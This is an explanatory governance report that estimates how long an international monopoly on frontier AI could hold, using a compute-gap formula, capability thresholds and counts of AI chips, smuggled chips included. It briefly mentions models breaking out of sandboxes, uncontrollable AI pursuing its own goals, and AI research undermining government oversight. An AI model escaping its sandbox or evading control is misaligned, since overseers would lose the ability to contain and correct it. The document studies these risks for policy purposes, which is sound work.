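# Estimating how long a monopoly on frontier AI could hold

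## The question and the basic calculation

A monopoly on frontier AI is a proposed arrangement in which governments let one project develop the most capable AI systems and forbid everyone else to do so. No government has set one up. The permitted developer, or *sanctioned project*, could belong to a single state or to many. An *outsider* is any state, firm or group beyond its control, whether or not it signed the agreement. The arrangement is meant to stop a *dangerous capability* from spreading, such as the ability to design a pandemic virus or to automate AI research. The *holding time* runs from the start of the arrangement until an outsider has that capability.

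Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of computation on specialised chips. These chips are scarce, expensive and fairly easy to detect, so governments can hope to keep most of them from outsiders. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a stock of chips that is far too small today may be large enough in a few years. Estimating how long a monopoly could hold means estimating how many years it would take for the outsiders' chips to be enough.

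### Why governments might want a single project

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives a toy example of a race between two countries that could each build superintelligence. One country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects the rival to rush, it has a strong reason to rush too. If it is confident that the rival is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk in exchange for a better position if things go well, and it may easily decide not to rush.

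A single project would remove rivals from the frontier, and supporters hope that its staff could then spend their time on safety research instead of on staying ahead. Confidence that they have this time is justified only while outsiders cannot build the system, and governments that expect the regime to fail soon have little reason to join.

To estimate how much delay would be worthwhile, Carlsmith weighs the yearly gain in safety against what people lose by waiting for the benefits of safe AI. He assumes a background death rate of about 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety researchers could achieve that much each year for years, though maybe not for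 decades. A holding time of three or four years would then be well worth having, even if it sounds short for a treaty.

### The idea of an international monopoly

The committee behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for the control of atomic energy, unanimously concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. It proposed that an international body control uranium and thorium, including the mines. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) adapt the plan to AI. Their International Monopoly would control the supply of advanced chips and might also keep its training techniques secret.

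Emery-Xu and colleagues see one large practical advantage of a monopoly over a treaty that limits what each state may train. Inspectors would only have to make sure that nobody could build the technology outside the monopoly, without examining national training runs to separate the permitted from the forbidden. In a footnote, they name continued algorithmic progress as a key caveat and cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a computer vision model halves every six months. They think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly is the best option. The atomic plan failed, and any state that captured the organisation would hold enormous power.

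Other proposals differ in how exclusive the project would be. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory on the model of the European particle physics centre. Such a laboratory need not forbid rivals, but it would tie up their money: the more a country invests in the joint project, the less likely it is to be hiding another of similar size. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a proposal from an AI company, goes the whole way. One highly secure facility would be the only institution in the world with permission to do advanced AI research beyond a set level, and all such work elsewhere would stop at once. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

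More recently, the research group Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. In the same series, Forethought recommends Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global satellite communications system, as a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, arguing that the main uses of AGI will probably be commercial. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead favours companies that investors everywhere can buy into, under a framework set by government, and argues that this is more practical than any of those three models, especially if AGI comes soon.

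The main differences between these designs that affect the holding time are which chips stay outside the monopoly and how many people could take its methods elsewhere. Planners of a central project must account for both. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated division to track adversaries' progress, with plans ready in case an adversary develops AGI or steals the project's model.

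### A monopoly and a halt

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a general halt, in which no one continues frontier AI development. It builds on a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. Governments would ban training runs above a compute limit, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would weaken the limit. People could keep using existing models.

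Outsiders weaken a halt and a monopoly in the same way, because they need less compute every year. Barnett also points out that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same mechanisms as stopping it, and thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. Still, a halt and a monopoly differ in ways that matter to the estimate.

A sanctioned project keeps producing new methods and stronger models, which employees can take with them when they leave and spies can steal. A halt leaves less to steal but also less room for safety work on new systems, which Carlsmith regards as the main use of the time gained. He also describes a trade-off in having rival states approve each next step together, because they must see how it works and may use what they learn in their own secret programmes, which would shorten the time available.

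The holding time refers to a fixed capability, so it ends when someone outside the monopoly reaches that capability, even if the monopoly keeps its lead indefinitely. For example, if quite modest AI lets a small group make a biological weapon, as Emery-Xu and colleagues think likely, a group with such AI gains that ability however far ahead the sanctioned project has moved.

### The terms of the calculation

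A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as 3.7 × 0.25. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, however fast they are performed. Sastry and colleagues put the training compute of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, at 990 trillion operations a second and assume that training achieves 30% of it. At that speed, a single H100 would need more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would need about eleven weeks.

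The *outside stock* is the AI chips that outsiders can use for training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*, so two chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

The *efficiency rate*, written g, is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If g is 3, a capability that takes nine units of compute this year will take three next year and one the year after. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, nearly all the evidence suggests that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. The estimates are very uncertain, and much of the gain may come from better training data, so the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is a poor description.

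*Catch-up progress* is easy to confuse with *frontier progress*. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed for a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the gain in the best attainable capability that better methods and data bring at a given amount of compute. If the first party up a mountain took six weeks, later climbers who do it in two with a map and better boots have made catch-up progress, while a party that uses its six weeks to climb a higher mountain has made frontier progress. Sastry and colleagues draw a related contrast between the falling compute needed to match a particular model, such as GPT-4, and the rising compute needed to train the best model of the day.

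When the sanctioned project already has a capability, outsiders who want it are catching up. If a halt came early enough, nobody would have the dangerous capability, and outsiders would have to develop it without knowing that it was possible. A rate measured on catch-up may overestimate how fast they would do so.

### The formula

Let C be the training compute that the dangerous capability needs today, and A the largest training budget, also in FLOP, that outsiders can gather for one run. After t years the requirement has fallen to C/gᵗ. Outsiders can afford the run once it has come down to A, so the waiting time T satisfies C/gᵀ = A. Taking logarithms gives

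T = ln(C/A) / ln(g)

If A is at least as large as C, the waiting time is zero, and it is too late for the regime to prevent anything by limiting chips.

Suppose the capability needs a hundred times the compute that outsiders can gather. At g = 10, the gap shrinks to tenfold after one year and closes after two. At g = 3, four years of progress cut the requirement by a factor of 81, and the gap closes after 4.2 years.

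Carlsmith does the same calculation in words. He uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes g roughly 2.8. At that rate, an outsider with 10% of a paused leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The estimate's 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, so the outsider with 1% could take from 2.8 to 7.8 years. These are times to match the leader, but the dangerous capability may need more or less compute than the leader has used. If it needs ten times more, the outsider with 1% has a thousandfold gap to close, which takes 6.6 years at the central rate. If it needs less than the leader has used, the wait is shorter.

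Because the holding time depends on the logarithm of the outsiders' budget, cutting that budget to a tenth adds a fixed amount of time rather than making the holding time ten times longer. It adds 2.1 years at g = 3, one year at g = 10, and under seven months at g = 60. Modest errors in counting chips also have little effect. Missing half of the outsiders' budget overstates the holding time by about eight months at g = 3 and by less than four at g = 10.

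An error in g is worse, because it scales the whole answer. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The upper end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. The hundredfold gap closes in 4.2 years if g is 3, and in a little over one year if g is 60.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds A fixed, but a real outside stock of chips grows through smuggling and new factories and shrinks as chips fail. The stock's yearly growth factor multiplies g, the efficiency rate. If outsiders double their stock every year and g is 3, the gap shrinks by a factor of six each year, and the time to close a hundredfold gap falls from 4.2 years to 2.6.

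T is also the date when a training run becomes feasible, and the model arrives only when the run ends, perhaps months later. The length of the run affects A as well, because outsiders with few chips can accumulate more compute by running them for longer.

Leaks can bypass the calculation, because an outsider who steals a finished model does not need to train one. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it; Barnett gives 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a frontier model and only a few for running it. Outsiders can also get the dangerous capability from a model trained with less than C by using more compute when they run it, for longer reasoning or many attempts.

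Researchers have measured g in an open and crowded field. Carlsmith expects it to fall if a pause reduces the number of researchers and the compute for their experiments, but notes that AI systems able to do the research could raise it. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding for at least a few years.

The estimate starts with C, because nobody can measure a gap to an unspecified capability. The second step is the outside stock, which determines A. The third is g, first as measured and then as it would be for outsiders with fewer chips and fewer skilled people. Corrections follow for leaks and stolen models, then for the compute used to run models, and then for how small a training run or cluster inspectors could still catch. The numbers are worth combining only after these corrections, and the result can then be compared with how long past leads have lasted.

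## Choosing the dangerous capability and its training cost

Estimating the holding time requires choosing a target capability, one that would mean the regime had failed if anyone outside the project developed it. If the estimator sets the target too high, the holding time will look long, but outsiders may do great harm before they reach it. A target that is too low counts the regime as having failed when outsiders build a model that threatens nobody. The target must also be described precisely enough that two people testing the same model would agree on whether it qualifies.

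### Barnett's four criteria

Barnett calls an AI system catastrophically dangerous if it meets any of these criteria:

- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially help to develop a system that causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it helps to develop such a system.

Because modification counts, a tester has to examine the model without its safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. An outsider who stole the model, or trained an equal one, could leave the protections off, so Fable and Mythos count as the same system in an estimate of how long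 a monopoly could hold.

A model that can do AI research may be unable to hurt anyone by itself, but Barnett includes it because it may develop catastrophically dangerous successors. Such a model would also weaken governments' means of control. Governments can limit training because it takes thousands of chips, but a research model could run on far fewer and still find better algorithms. Governments can also interview human researchers and notice when a secret programme recruits them, but this achieves little once AI systems do the research. Barnett adds that developers may find such a model especially tempting to build because its danger is less obvious than a weapon's.

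A model that speeds up research raises g, the efficiency rate in the formula. Suppose outsiders need 100 times their present budget to train a model that doubles the pace of their research, and 1,000 times to train one that can do catastrophic harm directly. If g stays at 3, they can train the harmful model after 6.3 years. But they can train the research model after 4.2 years, and from then on the budget required for the harmful model falls threefold every six months instead of every year. The remaining tenfold reduction takes about one year rather than 2.1, so they can train the harmful model after 5.2 years. Outsiders with few chips for experiments might gain less.

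"Substantially help" is still too vague for a test, since programmers already use chatbots to write machine-learning code. Barnett himself says nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off catastrophically dangerous AI development on its own. The danger levels that AI companies define for their own models are the closest thing to a concrete test.

### Three candidate levels

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Anthropic's similar Tier 2 requires a model to run cyber operations entirely by itself, develop new means of attack, and adapt to stay inside the systems it has entered. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 falls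 short of that, although the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in a company test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An estimator who names only "advanced cyber capability" as the target could therefore conclude either that frontier models have reached it or that they have not, depending on which company's definition applies.

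The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 distinguishes between known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

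Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, after teams of experts had used the model on difficult scenarios. In one, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging how new its ideas were. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the verdict but wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed it. Anyone who uses CB-2 in an estimate has the same problem, because the level has no clear pass mark, even though its meaning is clear.

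A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The rule covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. thezvi disputes that assessment. Anthropic's central estimate for the speed-up was 1.88 times, but 32 of 100 refits of the data put it at two or more.

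METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The index behind these figures covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the finding on trust.

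Doubling the pace of research is far short of automating it. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate the company's AI research. An estimator has to specify which of the two is the target. One company says it has doubled the pace or is about to, while full automation may need much more compute.

A regime that cannot tolerate any of these capabilities lasts only until outsiders reach the easiest one. Anthropic has declared its research level met, while CB-2 has not been reached. This suggests that the research level may come first, though the tests are too different to be sure. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons, so an estimator should record a level's exact wording and date rather than rely on its name.

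A declaration by a developer inside the sanctioned project does not end the holding time. But several companies may have the capability before the regime begins, and any that stayed outside the project would reduce the holding time to zero. Ordering such a company to delete its model would not solve this problem because, as Barnett points out, ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and nobody can prove to other states that all of them are gone.

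### Attaching a compute figure

We can estimate C, the training compute that the capability needs today, by finding a model that has the capability and checking how much compute its training used. Epoch AI estimates about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. These estimates differ by a factor of 7.6, even though the two leading models came out within a month of each other in the summer of 2025.

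Neither figure shows what it took to train GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5.2. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) wrote that frontier developers had become reluctant to share even basic details such as the compute they used. They also cite a finding that compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. If that pace had continued from Grok 4, the largest run behind a model released in November 2026 would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly fifty times the estimate for GPT-5. This is only an extrapolation, and GPT-5 shows that a leading model can use far less compute than the largest run of its day.

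Overestimating C by a factor of k adds ln(k)/ln(g) years to the holding time the formula gives, and underestimating it by the same factor subtracts the same number of years. The size of the error doesn't depend on the outsiders' budget.

| Error in C | Shift at g = 3 | Shift at g = 10 | Shift at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 year | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 7.6 times (GPT-5 to Grok 4) | 1.8 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
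| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 50 times | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |

At g = 3, a tenfold error in the target can change a four-year holding time to two years or six. At g = 10, the same error shifts the holding time by half as much, but the holding time is also half as long, so the proportional error is the same.

A published compute figure also goes out of date. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, and by November 2026 the compute needed to match it would have fallen to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at g = 3, or 4 × 10²⁴ at g = 10. An estimator who uses the original figure as today's requirement treats fifteen months of past progress as if it were still to come.

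If a known model has the capability, its training compute is an upper limit on C, since less might have been enough. If it lacks the capability, that amount was too little with the methods and data its developer used. Anthropic's models have not reached CB-2, so their training compute would set no upper limit on what CB-2 requires, even if the company published it. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as its error in predicting the next word, from its capabilities, meaning the real problems it can solve. Performance improves smoothly as compute grows, but capabilities may appear abruptly, so the estimator cannot simply extend a performance trend to estimate C.

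If the dangerous capability is biological, specialised models also make its training cost harder to estimate. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at only 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of what OpenAI used for the language model GPT-3. A single H100, at the 30% of peak speed assumed earlier, could do that computation in about four days. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing a weapon. If such a tool were enough to develop one, limits on large training runs would give no holding time.

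### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training helps the leader as well as those behind. Pilz and colleagues model the performance p that a developer gets from a compute budget b as p = f(b), where f depends on the methods available at the time. Better methods raise f at every budget, so a developer can reach a given performance with a smaller budget (the *access effect*) and a higher performance with the same budget (the *performance effect*). The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

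They illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of the three can train a model with capability X. As methods improve, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, and finally the individual. By that time the large investor has moved well beyond X. In this simple version, budgets stay constant and everybody has the same methods.

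On those assumptions, a sanctioned project with a thousand times the outsiders' compute would stay 6.3 years ahead of them at g = 3, for as long as that ratio lasted. The outsiders would still gain each of its capabilities 6.3 years after it did. Pilz and colleagues expect real leaders to do better, because leaders increase their spending faster than others and keep some methods to themselves. But they also warn that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities, which is what supporters want a sanctioned project to do. Under a general halt, no leader benefits from the performance effect, but any progress in methods continues to widen access.

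### When a lead is enough

If governments mainly fear that a rival will out-compete them in a market or on a battlefield, the leader's advantage may be enough protection. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where even a slight edge can bring large rewards. But a pandemic virus kills people no matter how advanced their country's AI systems are. A lead helps against this kind of danger only if the leader uses the time to build defences.

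Such defences must be in place before outsiders have the capability. If the sanctioned project has it today and outsiders have a hundredfold gap to close, a defence that takes two years to develop and install would be ready well in time at g = 3, barely in time at g = 10, and too late at g = 60. If the defence is ready in time, governments could reasonably move the target up to the next capability they have no defence against.

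Cybersecurity is the most promising case, since defenders with a stronger model can find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. Mozilla has spent the year hardening its Firefox browser with successive Claude models, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. He also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous model's discovery figures. Earlier repairs had evidently left many flaws for a stronger model to find, so defenders have to repeat the work with each new model before outsiders have one as capable. Firefox is an easy case, because Mozilla controls the code and can send updates to its users. Operators of old industrial equipment may take years to install a repair. Pilz and colleagues add that some AI defences would need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates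 further risks.

Biology looks much less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. A cure would also have to be tested and manufactured, and AI can speed up only some of that. The better defence may be to control what an attacker needs besides the model, for instance by restricting laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments could do this during the holding time without a lead in AI.

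A lead loses its value as a defence when extra capability no longer makes a practical difference. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one today has almost no advantage. Similarly, attackers who can design a deadly enough weapon do not need to match the sanctioned project's capability. The project could still run many more copies of its models than the attackers could, which might help it search for attacks or test treatments, but it would have to rely on the number of copies rather than on better models.

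The lead may be no help against AI systems that pursue their own goals. If the project cannot control its most capable model, it cannot safely use that model for defence. The project could recognise the danger and choose not to build such a system, but the access effect would still bring it within reach of others.

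## Counting the chips outside the project

The budget A depends on how many AI chips outsiders can bring together for one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives some of the fullest public estimates of who owns these chips, based on company accounts and analysts' reports. To get from those estimates to A, we need to decide which owners the regime would cover and exclude their chips, add the chips that the estimates miss, and convert the total into FLOP.

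### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI later found that it had counted Oracle's chips twice. The extra million H100-equivalents came to about 5% of the total, which also implies about 20 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the stock, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies had bought just over 5%. The remaining 24% or so belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to xAI, and to businesses and laboratories that buy their own chips. It also included many "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's name for purchases that governments outside the US support. These purchases made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

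Customs records offer a second way to count chips, by location instead of ownership. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports a similar split for the large clusters in its dataset, with 75% of their performance in the US and 15% in China. China's share by location is about twice its share by ownership. Smuggling could explain most of the difference, because the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips.

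The stock of chips grows so fast that any count is soon out of date. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Sales have been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, chip companies would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the total would pass 50 million by December. The ownership shares and the best smuggling estimate both refer to the end of 2025, so it is easiest to count the chips at that date and then adjust for growth since then.

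### From sales figures to owners

Chip companies rarely say how many chips they have sold, but they report revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines that revenue with average prices to estimate the number of chips, and checks the result against whatever the companies have disclosed. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, which has published shipment totals for its main chips, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium.

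The researchers then divide the sales among buyers. Nvidia has said its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI checks these shares against the buyers' capital spending on buildings and equipment. For example, analysts' estimates gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the part of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen, even though AI construction was booming. The researchers therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. They assign all of Google's own chips to Google, Amazon's to Amazon, and Huawei's to China.

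The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, almost all of them rented. For a monopoly, the owner usually matters more, because a government that controls the cloud company can cut off its customers. Some recently sold chips may still be in a server factory or an unfinished building. Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months after delivery, so somewhat fewer than 20 million chips were operational at the end of 2025.

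### Smuggled chips

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have brought in many anyway. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an early attempt to measure this trade in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Their central estimate was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000.

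Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 and puts it at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. First, they listed every public allegation of chips diverted from their declared buyers, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000, mostly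 newer chips, would equal about 111,000 H100s. No court has ruled on most of the allegations, and the researchers' model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

The number of undetected cases is the largest source of uncertainty. The researchers guess, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but they allow for anything from 10% to 80%. At 10%, the total number of diverted chips would be ten times the number investigators know about, and at 80% it would be 1.25 times.

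The other estimate starts from the black market inside China. Following Grunewald and Fist, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both estimates have wide ranges and include some of the same cases.

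Later trade data are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of hardware as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have passed through Malaysia alone. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). He said that Nvidia had not found proof against Megaspeed and had never knowingly diverted its technology.

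Adding 660,000 smuggled chips to the roughly 1.1 million that China obtained legally or made itself brings its share of the world's stock to about 9%. That is close to the 10% in the customs data, although the two figures cover slightly different periods.

### Rented, older and consumer chips

Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. They lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Until recently, American export rules restricted where chips went but not who used them, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally use a machine in Johor. In mid-November 2026, the US began requiring overseas data centres that serve customers in certain countries to identify the end users. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*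 reports that the new restrictions have largely cut off Chinese laboratories from the newest chips.

Rented chips count as part of the outside stock unless a government or company inside the regime could disconnect the customer. If Malaysia joined the regime, the chips in Johor would drop out of the count, even if Chinese companies were leasing them. If it stayed out, they would still count, including any owned by an American company, unless that company could shut them down remotely. Disconnecting a customer also requires knowing who it is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless some scheme requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

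Legal exports could add to China's stock before a regime begins. By May 2026, American officials had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, according to Business Today's *Nvidia faces California probe over restricted China chip flows and investor disclosures*. Most of the chips the rule allowed were in the class of Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in peak speed and has more memory. Delivering them all would therefore have raised China's legal stock by around three-quarters. But the approved chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

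The sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for the other companies, so older chips are missing. They matter little to the world total, since two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. The data also cover only dedicated AI chips from five large designers, which leaves out graphics cards in gaming computers. Those cards could matter if a regime accounted for nearly everything else. If a good gaming card did a tenth of the work of an H100, half a million of them would equal 50,000 H100s, though linking them together for one training run would be very hard.

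### From chips to training compute

An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40% *utilisation*, meaning 40% of peak speed, a single H100 running for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10²² FLOP

The 40% is an assumption. At the 30% that Sastry and colleagues used, the result would be about 9.5 × 10²¹, and outsiders who combine different kinds of chips over slow connections might do even worse.

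Training GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would occupy about 5,200 H100s for a year. Grok 4 would need about 40,000, and the previous section's extrapolated run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 240,000.

Epoch's figures for H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Most chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the count usually holds for 16-bit training too. Older chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic are an exception. Epoch compares their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, so for 16-bit training they count for about half of what they should. Outsiders who train with 8-bit numbers, as major AI companies now often do, could get up to twice as many operations from each chip as they would with 16-bit numbers.

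Peak speed also doesn't measure memory or the connections between chips. Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their performance in practice, so China's stock may be less useful for training than its size suggests.

The outside stock belongs to many owners, most of whom would be using their chips for something other than training a frontier model. Even a company that exists to build AI uses only part of its compute to train its best model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. Outsiders' chips are also scattered across sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It therefore makes sense to calculate A twice, first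 assuming that every outside chip is used on a single run and then assuming that a tenth of them are.

### The outside stock under four memberships

At the end of 2025, the five American companies held about 14.2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese buyers held about 1.1 million. That leaves 4.7 million with other owners. This group should include the smuggled chips, since Nvidia's revenue includes their original sale. Subtracting 660,000 for them leaves about 4 million.

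There is no full public breakdown of those 4 million. xAI had about 600,000, and CoreWeave, also American, probably had more. The table assumes that half of the 4 million belongs to American owners and that only a tenth is in countries that would refuse to join the US and its allies. It also assumes that every member government gains control of all its companies' chips, including those abroad, and that China would find the smuggled chips on its territory if it joined.

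| Inside the regime | Assumed to be outside | Outside stock (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in a year, all chips | FLOP in a year, a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | China's legal chips, smuggled chips, half of the other 4 million | 3.8 million | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |
| US and allies | China's legal chips, smuggled chips, a tenth of the other 4 million | 2.2 million | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
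| US and China | Half of the other 4 million | 2.0 million | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Nearly everyone | Hidden chips only, equal to a tenth of those smuggled so far | 66,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |

The outside stock is almost sixty times larger when the US acts alone than when nearly everyone joins. The gap would be wider if other countries seized the American data centres on their soil. About 28% of the compute supplied since 2022 is outside the US, so such seizures would raise the outside stock in the first row to about 5.6 million.

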